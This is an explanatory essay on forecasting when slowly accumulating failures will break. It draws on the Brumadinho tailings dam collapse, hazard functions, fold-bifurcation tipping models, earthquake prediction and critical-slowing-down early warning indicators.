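# Forecasting when slowly accumulating failures will break

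## What a latent failure is and what it means to forecast its onset

A latent failure is a defect, a strain or a loss of safety margin that is already present in a system but has not yet caused a visible breakdown. Examples include a crack in an aircraft wing, phosphorus building up in the mud of a lake that still looks clear, and an AI agent misreading a file in the first minute of a long task and then relying on that misreading for hours. Forecasting the onset of such a failure means estimating when the breakdown will begin, which is usually harder than judging that the system is in bad shape.

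### The dam at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The dam held tailings, the wet, finely ground waste left from processing ore. The mining company Vale had stopped adding waste two and a half years earlier, in July 2016. Tailings normally gain strength as they settle and drain, so engineers tend to regard a closed dam as safer than a working one.

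*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019), the investigation that Vale commissioned, lists survey markers along the dam's crest, inclinometers to measure movement inside, ground radar, and gauges of internal water pressure. None of these registered any significant change before the collapse, and drone footage from a week earlier shows nothing wrong. Then the slope gave way in less than ten seconds, and within five minutes about three quarters of the stored waste had run out.

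*The slip surface mechanism of delayed failure of the Brumadinho tailings dam* (Zhu, Zhang and Puzrin, 2024) uses a computer model to reconstruct what happened inside the dam from its first wall in 1976 to its failure. The builders raised the dam in ten steps, setting each new wall further back than the last, on waste from earlier years that included layers of fine, weak material. In the model, parts of these layers began to shear under the weight above them while the dam was still growing. The sheared zones, or slip surfaces, kept spreading after 2016 because tailings creep, meaning they keep deforming slowly under a constant load. The main slip surface grew by 130 metres in the first year after closure and by about 50 metres over the next two. Then two slip surfaces merged. At a combined length of roughly 250 metres, their growth became unstable, and the failure spread through the dam in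 seconds. The surface of the dam had moved by only about 30 millimetres in the preceding year.

In this account, the slip surfaces were the latent failure. Their length was the slow variable, meaning the quantity whose gradual change weakens the system, and 12:28 p.m. was the onset time. A trigger is an event, often a small one, that sets off the breakdown once the system is weak enough. The engineers disagree about the trigger in this case. Robertson and colleagues ruled out earthquakes, blasting and the drilling under way that day. They blame creep combined with months of heavy rain, which reduced the strength of the soil above the water level. Brazil's Federal Police blamed drilling. Zhu and colleagues think creep could have caused the failure without a trigger.

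Critics objected that the creep in a crucial laboratory test came almost entirely from the grease at the ends of the sample. In their *Reply to* those critics, Zhu, Zhang and Puzrin (2025) answer that subtracting the critics' own figures for grease would mean the tailings grew taller under a constant load, which is hardly believable. This is a good answer about the grease, but the larger theory still rests on rather little creep data, as they partly concede. So specialists still disagreed about why the dam broke when it did, six years after the collapse and with video of the event and samples of the material to study.

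### Whether, how near and when

Forecasters can ask whether a weakened system will break within a stated period, how close it is to breaking, or when it will break. These questions are easy to confuse. At Brumadinho, people tried to answer all three, with very uneven results.

Vale's engineers did fairly well at predicting whether the dam would collapse. *Brazil miner Vale knew deadly dam had heightened risk of collapse* (Eisenhammer, 2019) describes an internal report from 3 October 2018 that put the dam's annual chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000, twice the company's limit. The engineers placed it in an "attention zone" with nine others out of the 57 they studied. They also named static liquefaction, in which wet, loose ground suddenly turns into a heavy liquid, as one of the two most likely ways it could fail. The dam failed that way less than four months later.

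But a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year doesn't help predict the date. Spread evenly over the year, it gives about a 1 in 16,000 chance of a collapse in the 114 days between the report and the disaster. No one would move a canteen for a risk that small, and the mine's canteen stayed just downhill of the dam. Vale said afterwards that no report had mentioned an imminent risk. The estimate may have been much too low. A single collapse can't prove that, but when an event given a 1 in 16,000 chance happens, people should suspect the estimate before blaming bad luck.

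Estimates of how near the dam was to failing varied with who made them. Engineers express nearness as a factor of safety, the strength of a slope divided by the load on it, so that a value of 1 means failure. Robertson and colleagues report that the designers of the sixth raising calculated factors below the required level, while those of the seventh found theirs acceptable. The figures changed over the years partly because engineers changed their assumptions about the strength of the tailings. In September 2018 an outside auditor declared the dam stable and made 17 recommendations. After the collapse, the panel judged that the dam had been "marginally stable".

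Even if someone had reached that last verdict in 2016, they would not have known when the dam would fail. A marginally stable dam stands until something uses up its remaining margin, so forecasting the failure also requires knowing how fast the margin is shrinking. At Brumadinho that speed kept changing, and the instruments could not measure it.

Attempts to calculate the date of the collapse came only afterwards. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, the dam collapses at about the right time, but they knew the date when they built the model, and the result is sensitive to its inputs. They had two laboratory creep tests and used the one whose stresses better matched conditions in the dam. With the other, the modelled dam collapses in January 2017, two years early. They also had to set how far the tailings can shear before losing their strength. Laboratory values ran from 4 to 10 percent, and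 they used 6. The modelled dam fails two months after closure if the value is 4 percent, and may never fail if it is 30 percent, though no test came near 30. A forecaster with the same model and measurements in 2016 could have justified a warning, but could hardly have justified naming the year of the collapse.

Satellite measurements did better, though only when analysed after the collapse. Ground that is about to give way often speeds up first, and plotting 1 divided by its velocity against time may give a straight line that reaches zero at the moment of failure. The landslide researcher Dave Petley, writing for the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2021), describes such a plot for the Brumadinho dam. The data are noisy and any one point on the dam is hard to interpret, but together the points would have dated the collapse to within a few days. The predicted dates also shifted as measurements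 were added, and at one spot a window that was correct 75 days ahead became wrong with the next measurements. Robertson and colleagues, who also analysed satellite data after the collapse, thought the movement was consistent with ordinary settling and was not a warning by itself.

### Survival and hazard

Some notation makes the difference between *whether* and *when* exact. Let T be the onset time, which is unknown. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the system is still standing at time t:

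S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given survival so far, divided by the length of that interval. Picture a large number of identical systems. Of those still standing at time t, a fraction h(t)·dt fails in the next instant dt, so S falls at the rate h(t)·S(t). Dividing by S and adding up from time zero, when everything stands and S = 1, gives

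S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral is the system's total hazard up to time t. Two systems with the same total have the same chance of having survived, however the hazard was spread over the years. Here are three imaginary structures, each with a total hazard of 1 over a decade, with time measured in years.

| Hazard rate per year | Fails in year 1 | Standing after 5 years | Standing after 10 years | Fails in year 10, if standing after 9 |
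|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: h = 0.1 | 9.5% | 61% | 37% | 9.5% |
| Rising: h = 0.02t | 1.0% | 78% | 37% | 17% |
| Falling: h = 0.2 − 0.02t | 17% | 47% | 37% | 1.0% |

A structure can have the same 63 percent chance of failing within ten years whether its hazard is falling, constant or rising, but the likely timing of the failure differs greatly. After nine years without a failure, the structure is less likely to fail in the next year than when it was new if the hazard is falling, and more likely if it is rising. If the hazard is constant, the chance is the same as when it was new. An annual figure on its own, like Vale's 1 in 5,000, is easily read as a constant hazard because it doesn't show the trend.

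If Zhu and colleagues are right about creep, the closed dam is a real case of falling hazard. Under a constant load, creep slows down, and so does the spread of the slip surfaces. A dam that survives its first few years after closure is very unlikely to fail from creep later, unless heavy rain or an earthquake restarts their growth. Someone who argued in January 2019 that each quiet month made a collapse less likely would have been reasoning correctly about closed dams in general, even though this one was about to collapse.

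A hazard rate depends on what the forecaster knows. The hazard declines with time for someone who knows only that the dam closed in 2016, but it would have been climbing steeply for someone who could see the slip surfaces approaching their critical length. Much of the work on early warning involves looking for something measurable that tracks the hidden slow variable, so that forecasters can detect the rising hazard.

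### Stable states and the ball in the valley

The usual explanation for why a system can stand for years and then fail suddenly starts from feedback, in which the result of a change acts back on the change itself. Restoring feedback shrinks a disturbance, while amplifying feedback enlarges it. A state is stable if restoring feedback returns the system to it after a small push.

Wet soil can show either kind. When grains in dense soil slide past one another, they have to ride up over their neighbours. This widens the gaps between them, so the water pressure in the gaps drops and the grains press together harder, which makes the soil resist further sliding. In loose soil, as Robertson and colleagues explain, the grains tend to collapse into the gaps instead. If that happens quickly, the water takes up part of the load, its pressure jumps, and the grains lose contact and friction. More of them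 slide, and the pressure rises again. Once enough of the Brumadinho dam was in this loop, the rest could fail without an outside push.

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, use a standard picture for the general case. The state of the system is a ball at the bottom of a valley, and the steepness of the sides represents the strength of the restoring feedback. When the sides are steep, a ball pushed a little way up rolls straight back. As the slow variable changes, the valley gets shallower and the ball takes longer to return, which is the basis of the warning signs known as critical slowing down. At the tipping point the valley disappears, so the present state can't persist and the ball rolls into another valley, perhaps a distant one.

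The picture is useful but misleading in some ways. A real ball has momentum and would swing back and forth. The drawing usually represents the equation dx/dt = −dV/dx, where x is the state and V is the height of the ground, so the speed depends only on the slope, as if the ball were moving through syrup. The drawing also doesn't show that systems with delayed feedback do overshoot.

The ball can leave before the valley vanishes, although the ball-and-valley picture suggests otherwise. Dakos and colleagues point out that a large enough shock can throw a system out of its valley, and they expect little warning in such cases. Conditions may also change too quickly for the system to keep up with the moving valley floor.

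The problem is more basic for the dam, because a layer of brittle tailings stays weaker after it shears, whereas a ball that rolls back to the bottom of its valley is undamaged. This kind of damage accumulates without any obvious slowing of recovery, and there may be no recovery to time. What one should try to measure therefore depends greatly on whether a latent failure resembles a flattening valley or a spreading crack.

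### How to score a warning

A warning system that sounds all the time will catch every breakdown, so evaluating one requires at least two scores. The detection rate is the share of systems that break and set off the alarm beforehand. The false-alarm rate is the share of systems that do not break but set it off anyway. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises both. Where breakdowns are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

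Suppose we treat Vale's attention zone as an alarm and count outcomes up to the day of the collapse. The one dam that broke was on the list, so the detection rate is 100 percent, from a sample of one. Nine of the 56 other dams were also on the list, a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Some of those nine may have been just as weak but survived by luck, or were failing more slowly. Whether an alarm is false depends on the period counted, so a longer count might have turned some of them into detections.

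The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes an indicator's performance over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen system that broke had a higher warning score than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect indicator gets 1. By attention zone alone, the Brumadinho dam ranks above 47 of the others and ties with nine, which gives an AUC of 0.92. That would be an excellent result in most fields, but the list it came from has no dates. The AUC measures how well an indicator separates systems that break from systems that don't, so an indicator can have a high AUC without giving any information about when a system will break.

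Lead time, the interval between the warning and the onset, has to be scored separately from detection. A seismograph near the mine recorded faint vibrations starting about 28 seconds before the dam first visibly moved, probably from material inside that was already losing strength. That counts as a detection, but it would not have left enough time to evacuate the canteen. The satellite method might give weeks of warning, but it was tried on a dam already known to have collapsed, and its false-alarm rate will be unknown until someone runs it on many dams that stood.

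A forecast of the date needs to be checked for how wide its window was as well as whether the onset fell inside it. For the Brumadinho dam collapse, "some time this century" and "the last week of January 2019" would both have been correct, but Vale could have used only the second to decide which week to keep people out of the canteen.

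## Why a weakened system breaks at one moment and not another

The rival explanations for the Brumadinho collapse included gradual weakening (creep) and an outside disturbance (drilling). Mathematicians who study tipping points sort causes in a similar way. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three kinds of tipping. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slowly changing variable reaches the tipping point. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. A fourth kind can occur in connected systems, when one system tips and causes another to tip.

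How well anyone can predict the date depends on which of these causes the break, and a very simple model shows why.

### The fold model

The standard model of a tipping point is

dx = (α − x²)dt + σdW

Here x is the state of the system, and α is the slow variable, expressed as the system's remaining margin so that it falls to zero. W is random noise and σ is its strength.

Without noise, x rises when x² is less than α and falls when x² is greater. If α is positive, there is a stable resting point at x = √α and an unstable one at x = −√α. If x drops below the unstable point, it keeps falling, which represents collapse. As α shrinks, the two points move towards each other, and at α = 0 they meet and vanish. This is the fold bifurcation.

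In the ball-and-valley picture, the height of the ground is V(x) = x³/3 − αx. The valley floor, at x = √α, has height −(2/3)α^(3/2). The ridge, at x = −√α, has height (2/3)α^(3/2). So the barrier between the ball and collapse is

ΔV = (4/3)α^(3/2)

Without noise, forecasting the onset would mostly be a matter of measuring how fast α is falling, calculating when it will reach zero, and adding a short delay.

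### Shocks that tip the system early

Noise jostles the ball. Most of the kicks cancel out, but now and then a run of them in the same direction carries the ball over the ridge. The average wait for this is given by Kramers' law, after the physicist Hendrik Kramers. In one dimension, as Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, sets it out, the mean wait is

τ ≈ 2π / √(V″(floor)·|V″(ridge)|) · exp(2ΔV/σ²)

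where V″ is the curvature of the ground. In the fold model V″ = 2x, so both curvatures have size 2√α, and the formula becomes

τ ≈ (π/√α) · exp(8α^(3/2)/(3σ²))

We can divide time into equal intervals and treat each as a fresh attempt to cross the barrier, with a small chance p of success. The average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Because p shrinks exponentially as the barrier grows, the average wait grows exponentially.

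With σ = 0.3, the mean wait is about 157,500 time units when α = 0.5 and about 255 when α = 0.25. Halving the margin α lowers the barrier to a little over a third of its former height and makes the wait more than 600 times shorter.

Numbers from a real record show the same pattern. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) fits a fold model to sea temperatures that reflect the strength of a large system of Atlantic currents. The formula gives a mean wait for a collapse of more than a billion billion years at the margin estimated for the start of the decline, and about 50 years when a seventh of that margin is left. These figures assume that the currents have such a fold, but they show how abruptly random shocks can go from irrelevant to decisive as the margin shrinks.

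Kramers' law holds when the noise is weak compared with the barrier. It loses accuracy as the barrier gets low, which is when a forecaster would most like to use it. Berglund also gives the exact mean wait as a double integral. For α = 0.25 it comes to about 280, so the figure of 255 is roughly a tenth too low. Kramers' formula breaks down completely at the fold, where the barrier disappears. Because π/√α grows without limit as α goes to zero, the formula gives an infinite wait there, but the true mean, starting from x = 0, is about 9 time units. Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, attribute this kind of failure to vanishing curvatures and derive corrected formulas.

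Even an exact mean waiting time doesn't predict when a particular system will tip. While α stays fixed and the barrier is high, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the hazard rate is constant. With a mean of 255 time units, one system in twenty tips within the first 13 and one in twenty lasts beyond 760.

### Weakening and chance together

Most systems of interest are weakening while the shocks arrive. A system whose α starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0001 per time unit reaches the fold after 5,000 units. If 1/τ is the hazard rate at each moment and we add it up over time, as in the survival formula, then 5 percent of such systems have tipped by about time 1,100, half by 2,100 and 95 percent by 2,700, and almost none last until the fold.

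The slow weakening determines the window in which the system breaks, here about 1,600 time units wide, but the exact moment depends on random shocks. Measuring α more precisely would not narrow the window, because those shocks have not happened yet.

The timing is still much more predictable than in a system that stays at one margin. If the hazard were constant and half the systems had tipped by time 2,100, the first 5 percent would have tipped by about time 155 and the last 5 percent would tip after time 9,000. Herbert and Bouchet (2017), in *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation*, find more generally that when a system is losing stability, its escape times cluster around a peak and are always more predictable than under a fixed barrier.

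They also show that a single number, the strength of the noise relative to the speed of weakening, determines where the peak falls. The average break comes well before the tipping point if the noise is strong and the weakening slow, and just after it if the noise is weak and the weakening fast. With σ = 0.3, the changeover occurs when α falls by about 0.011 per time unit, a hundred times faster than in the example.

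Both cases seem to turn up in climate data. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) fits the fold model to two series. In one, the output of a climate model, the drift is so fast compared with the noise that early escape plays no role. In the other, an ice-core record, the drift is slow, and the median time of escape is 11,000 years before the median time for reaching the critical value. A forecaster who had calculated the tipping point perfectly would have been 11,000 years late. (This assumes that the ancient climate shift was a passage through a fold, and nobody can be sure of that.)

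A system can tip without reaching its tipping point. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016) describes a simulation in which the slow variable drifts towards a fold without reaching it, and the chance of tipping is still about 80 percent. A promise to stay below the threshold is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

### Why a system can overshoot its tipping point

When noise is weak, the opposite error is possible. The threshold passes, nothing happens, and people conclude that there was no threshold.

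Just past the fold, α is slightly negative and there is no resting point left. But x still has to pass through the region near zero, where the stable state used to be, and its speed there is only about |α|. In the fold model, this takes about π/√|α| time units, which is 31 if α is −0.01 and 314 if it is −0.0001.

If α keeps falling, the delay depends on how fast. The noise-free solution in *The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable* (Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib, 2025) implies that x runs away 2.34/r^(1/3) time units after the fold, where r is the rate at which α falls. With r = 0.0001, the delay is 50 time units and α reaches only −0.005. With r = 0.01, the delay is 11 units, but α reaches −0.11. Faster weakening therefore shortens the delay but carries α further past the fold. *The effect of timescale separation on the tipping window* (2025) likewise reports that,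 in a model of Atlantic circulation under chaotic forcing, the faster the forcing rises, the higher it is when the circulation meets the definition of collapse. Anyone who estimates a threshold from rapid collapses will therefore place it too far out and underestimate the risk of a slow approach.

The delay also leaves time to turn back. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derive a rule for how much time. Let R be the greatest distance beyond the threshold and t the total time spent beyond it. The system escapes tipping if

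d·R·t² ≤ 16

where d is the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, measured just before the threshold. In the fold model the recovery rate is 2√α, so d = 4 and the rule becomes R·t² ≤ 4. The system can survive a peak overshoot of 0.01 for 20 time units, but one of 0.04 for only 10.

Ritchie and colleagues test the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The present reflectivity is 0.47, and the model's threshold is about 0.53. When reflectivity peaks 0.02 above the threshold and stays above it for 11 units of model time, the humidity drops and then recovers. When reflectivity peaks 0.03 above the threshold and stays above it for 13.3 units, the monsoon shuts down.

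The rule assumes that the overshoot is shallow and slow. For larger overshoots, *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the permitted time shrinks more steeply as the overshoot grows. Noise also blurs the border between safe and unsafe overshoots. While the barrier is low or missing, a shock can push the system into collapse even if the rule permits the overshoot.

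### Change that is too fast

In rate-induced tipping, the valley never disappears. In the simplest example that Ashwin and colleagues give, it keeps its shape and slides sideways at a steady speed, with the ball trailing behind on the slope. Write the speed as c. In the notation of the fold model and without noise,

dx/dt = α − (x − ct)²

Now measure the ball's position relative to the moving valley, y = x − ct. This gives

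dy/dt = (α − c) − y²

which is the fold model again, with margin α − c in place of α. Moving the valley at speed c costs the system exactly as much as weakening it by c. Once c exceeds α, the ball can't keep up and goes over the ridge, even though a stable state exists at every moment.

When there is also noise, moving the valley greatly shortens the mean wait. With α = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and a stationary valley, the mean wait was about 157,500. If the valley moves at c = 0.25, the effective margin falls to 0.25 and the mean wait to 255, though an inspector who examined the valley at any instant would find it as deep as ever. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) describes the same combined effect in another model, where tipping becomes much more frequent when weak noise acts on a system whose conditions are changing.

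A small difference in the speed of change can decide whether a system breaks. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, rerun another of Ashwin and colleagues' examples, a model of the Earth's average temperature in which the critical rate is about 0.175. At a rate of 0.16 the temperature follows its moving equilibrium, but at 0.18 it departs from it. A forecaster therefore has to know how fast conditions are changing as well as how far they have changed. The date is also easier to narrow down, because the danger is concentrated during and just after the period of rapid change.

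### When one failure sets off another

A system with plenty of margin can still fail because a connected system failed. Fang and colleagues describe three patterns, each with a leading system and a following one. In a domino cascade, the first system tips and directly causes the second to tip. In a two-phase cascade, the first tips, but the second follows only after the outside pressure has increased further. Some researchers explain a stepwise climate shift about 34 million years ago this way, with the Atlantic currents tipping first and the Antarctic ice sheet later. In a joint cascade, the two systems tip together.

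The timing of a domino failure is hard to forecast because the second system breaks some time after the first, and a forecaster who watches only the second will miss what triggers it. Similarly, in the Brumadinho model, the two slip surfaces became critical by merging, so measuring either one alone would have understated the danger.

Fang and colleagues also review a network model of four parts of the climate system: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic currents and the Amazon rainforest. Each has its own fold, and a neighbour's tipping can advance or delay its break, but on balance the links destabilise the network. The ice sheets often tip first. In an extension of the model, temporarily overshooting a temperature target raises the risk of tipping by up to 72 percent, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on cases where a single system survives an overshoot.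 The thresholds and link strengths rest largely on expert judgment, so the model is better evidence about the order of failures than about their timing.

### Sandpiles and dragon kings

Some systems may never have been comfortably stable, although all of these accounts start with one that was. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a model of such a system, the sandpile. Grains fall one at a time onto random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge are lost. After a while the pile settles into a condition in which the next grain may do nothing, move a few grains, or set off an avalanche across the whole grid. The pile reaches this condition without any tuning, so the physicists called it self-organised criticality.

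Large avalanches are rarer than small ones, and over a wide range the sizes follow a power law, so doubling the size divides the frequency by the same factor anywhere in that range. Every avalanche, large or small, starts with one grain on one square. If you knew the height of every square and where the next grain would land, you could compute the avalanche exactly. Without that information, you can't tell from the start of an avalanche how large it will become, so there is little point in searching for a special warning of large ones.

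Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises and other extremes, thinks it is too early to give up on forecasting the largest events. He argues that they often have a different origin from the rest. He calls them dragon kings: "kings" because they are far larger than the pattern of smaller events would suggest, and "dragons" because of their different origin. They usually arise from amplifying feedback or a tipping point that comes into play only under certain conditions. If he is right, the approach of those conditions may be measurable, and the event partly predictable. His examples include the worst releases of radiation from nuclear plants, where an accident overwhelmed the safety systems and escalated out of control, and the largest stock market crashes, whose timing he and his colleagues have tried to predict with models of accelerating growth.

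A statistical test can show that the largest events are too large for the power law, but that doesn't mean they can be forecast. The test uses a list of past events without their dates. To forecast such an event, somebody also has to find the special mechanism behind it and show that the mechanism leaves traces beforehand.

### The evidence from earthquakes

Earthquakes seem to fit the sandpile model. Plate motion loads faults slowly, and slips release the strain suddenly. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, over a very wide range of sizes. This pattern is consistent with self-organised criticality, although other mechanisms can also produce power laws.

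The best-known attempt to predict when an earthquake would strike was at Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas Fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 the United States Geological Survey forecast another by 1993, with 95 percent confidence, and scientists installed many instruments in the area. The forecast was about right on the place and size, but the earthquake came in September 2004, eleven years after the forecast's deadline, and the instruments recorded no clear warning in the days before. Parkfield ought to have been a favourable case for Sornette's side, because a distinctive event kept recurring on a well-watched fault.

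Smaller earthquakes precede some large ones. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan two days before the magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011. But only about one earthquake in twenty precedes a larger one nearby within days, and seismologists cannot reliably tell in advance which ones will. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning records from 90 large earthquakes and reported that faults began to slip faster about two hours beforehand. Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard then found that the signal disappeared when they removed noise shared by nearby stations. Even if the signal is real, it appeared only in the combined records, so it could not yet warn of a particular earthquake.

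The evidence so far favours Bak and his colleagues on predicting when large earthquakes will happen, but it doesn't rule out dragon kings. Some geologists think that individual faults produce their largest earthquakes more often than would be expected from the frequency of smaller ones, and the records are too short to show whether they are right.

The simple sandpile also fails to reproduce aftershocks. Its avalanches start at more or less random times, whereas real earthquakes trigger others. The rate of aftershocks falls roughly in proportion to one divided by the time since the main shock. Seismologists use this pattern to issue useful forecasts of the hazard rate, which may jump a hundredfold or more after a large shock and then decline over weeks and months, but they still can't predict the day on which a fault that has been quiet for a century will slip.

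## Slower recovery as a warning sign: how critical slowing down works and where it fails

Seismologists have found no measurement that tracks how close a quiet fault is to slipping. In systems that weaken like the fold model, the recovery rate might serve as such a measurement because it falls to zero as the system approaches the fold. This decline, called critical slowing down, appeals to forecasters mainly because they can look for it without knowing what the slow variable is or where the threshold lies.

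The ecologist Christian Wissel described the effect in 1984, but it attracted little interest for about twenty years. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and nine colleagues brought together the theory and the early evidence in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, the field's founding synthesis (reprinted as a chapter of Dakos 2011, *Expecting the Unexpected*). They expected similar symptoms before the collapse of a fish population, a market crash or an epileptic seizure, because very different systems behave alike near a critical point. They also thought such points were extremely difficult to predict, and they offered signs that a threshold may be approaching rather than estimates of when it would be crossed.

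### From slower recovery to variance and autocorrelation

The fold model, dx = (α − x²)dt + σdW, has its stable resting point at x = √α. Let y be the distance from that point, so that x = √α + y. Then

α − x² = −2√α·y − y²

When y is small, y² is much smaller still. Dropping it linearises the model:

dy = −λy dt + σdW, with λ = 2√α

Here λ is the recovery rate. Without noise, y decays as exp(−λt), so a disturbance halves every 0.69/λ time units. As the margin α goes to zero, λ does too, and disturbances stop dying out.

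Nobody can see λ directly in a record of natural fluctuations, but it affects their size. Over a short time dt, the restoring pull multiplies y by 1 − λdt, which multiplies the variance v by about 1 − 2λdt. Meanwhile the noise adds σ²dt. The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, at 2λv = σ², so

variance = σ²/(2λ)

The recovery rate also affects how long fluctuations last. Take two measurements separated by a time Δt. On average, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of the first deviation is still there at the second, and the kicks that arrived in between have nothing to do with it. Therefore

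lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

With one measurement per time unit, a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance tenfold. In the fold model, λ falls that far only after 99 percent of the margin is gone, with α down from 0.25 to 0.0025.

| Margin left | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
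| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 |

Because λ depends on the square root of the margin, most of its change comes near the tipping point, and a noisy system may tip before then. In the earlier example of a weakening system, where α starts at 0.5, half the systems have tipped by time 2,100, when α is still 0.29. By then the autocorrelation has risen only from 0.24 to 0.34, and the variance by 31 percent.

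A single reading of either statistic doesn't show how near the tipping point is. The variance depends on σ, which is usually unknown, and the autocorrelation depends on the sampling interval. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, prefer to convert the autocorrelation ρ back into a recovery rate, λ = −ln(ρ)/Δt, which removes that dependence. But even an exact value of λ would not give the distance to the tipping point. If the restoring term in the model were bx² instead of x², the recovery rate would be 2√(αb), so without knowing b, the same λ could correspond to any distance.

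### How analysts look for a rise

Analysts therefore usually look for a trend in the indicators. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out what has become the standard procedure.

The analyst first fits a smooth curve to the record and subtracts it, because a leftover trend makes neighbouring measurements resemble one another, which inflates the autocorrelation. But a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for.

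The next step is to compute the indicators within a moving window, often half the length of the record, which advances one measurement at a time. A long window gives steadier estimates but blurs how the indicators change over time. The measurements also have to be frequent enough. Dakos and colleagues point out that many sampling schemes deliberately space measurements far apart to avoid autocorrelation, and such data are of little use here.

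The analyst then summarises the trend with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of indicator values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise gives a τ of 1 and a steady fall gives −1. Because τ depends only on the order of the values, an autocorrelation that rises steadily from 0.37 to 0.38 gets the same τ as one that rises steadily from 0.37 to 0.90.

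High values of τ are also common by chance. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when the system isn't changing, and the usual significance tables don't apply. The trend can instead be compared with trends in artificial data. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) split each indicator series into waves of different frequencies, shift every wave by a random amount and add them up again. This preserves the typical smoothness of the series but removes any systematic rise. They make 1,000 copies this way and count how many have a steeper linear trend than the original.

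Clarke and colleagues then run this test on thousands of simulated systems approaching a fold and on controls whose slow variable stays fixed. The share of each group that triggers an alarm gives the detection and false-alarm rates, from which they calculate the AUC. Real data seldom come with controls. Comparing the data with scrambled copies can show that a rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that an approaching tipping point caused it.

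Small samples make estimates of the margin very imprecise. When the true autocorrelation is 0.37, an estimate from 100 measurements will fall between about 0.18 and 0.56 95% of the time. Under the fold model, those limits correspond to margins from a third of the true value to nearly three times it.

In the example of the weakening system, taking one measurement per time unit gives 2,100 measurements by the median time of tipping. The formulas give an average autocorrelation of 0.26 over the first half of that record and 0.31 over the second, with a sampling error of about 0.04 in the difference. The variance gives a somewhat clearer signal, rising by 14 percent with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points. So even a correct analysis of a system that really was heading for a fold would often have produced only weak evidence by the time the system broke. Field results are also mixed.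 *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), for example, reports a failure to anticipate the collapse of honey bee colonies.

### Lopsidedness, flickering and patterns in space

Other indicators use information that the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation leave out. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the fluctuations are, comes from the y² term that the linear model drops. With α = 0.25, a system half a unit from rest moves back at a speed of 0.75 from the safe side but only 0.25 from the side towards collapse, so it spends more time on the dangerous side. Skewness can also grow because the shocks are getting stronger, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that recovery is slowing down.

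Flickering occurs when strong noise pushes a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. Variance rises because the system spends time in both states. This may be a useful warning for a lake, which can turn murky for a while and clear again, but it comes too late for a dam, because the first shift to the other state is the disaster itself.

Spectral indicators separate slow fluctuations from fast ones. In the linear model, the strength of fluctuations at angular frequency ω is proportional to σ²/(λ² + ω²). When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the slowest fluctuations become a hundred times stronger, while the fastest hardly change. Detrended fluctuation analysis tests for longer memory over a range of time lags. Fang and colleagues note that it helps reduce false alarms from slow drifts, but it needs more than 100 data points to be reliable.

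Spatial indicators compare many places at one moment. As each patch of a forest recovers more slowly, differences between patches should grow and neighbouring patches should become more alike. A single satellite image might then replace years of measurements at one spot. This works best when the patches are similar to begin with. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that the spatial variance on an irregular network is the sum of two parts. One comes from random fluctuations and usually grows near a tipping point, while the other comes from lasting differences between the nodes and may grow or shrink. In Masuda's simulations, the same indicator on the same network can rise or fall as tipping approaches, depending on which parameter is changing. Subtracting a baseline reading for each node, taken at a safer time, makes the spatial variance a better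 indicator but does little for skewness.

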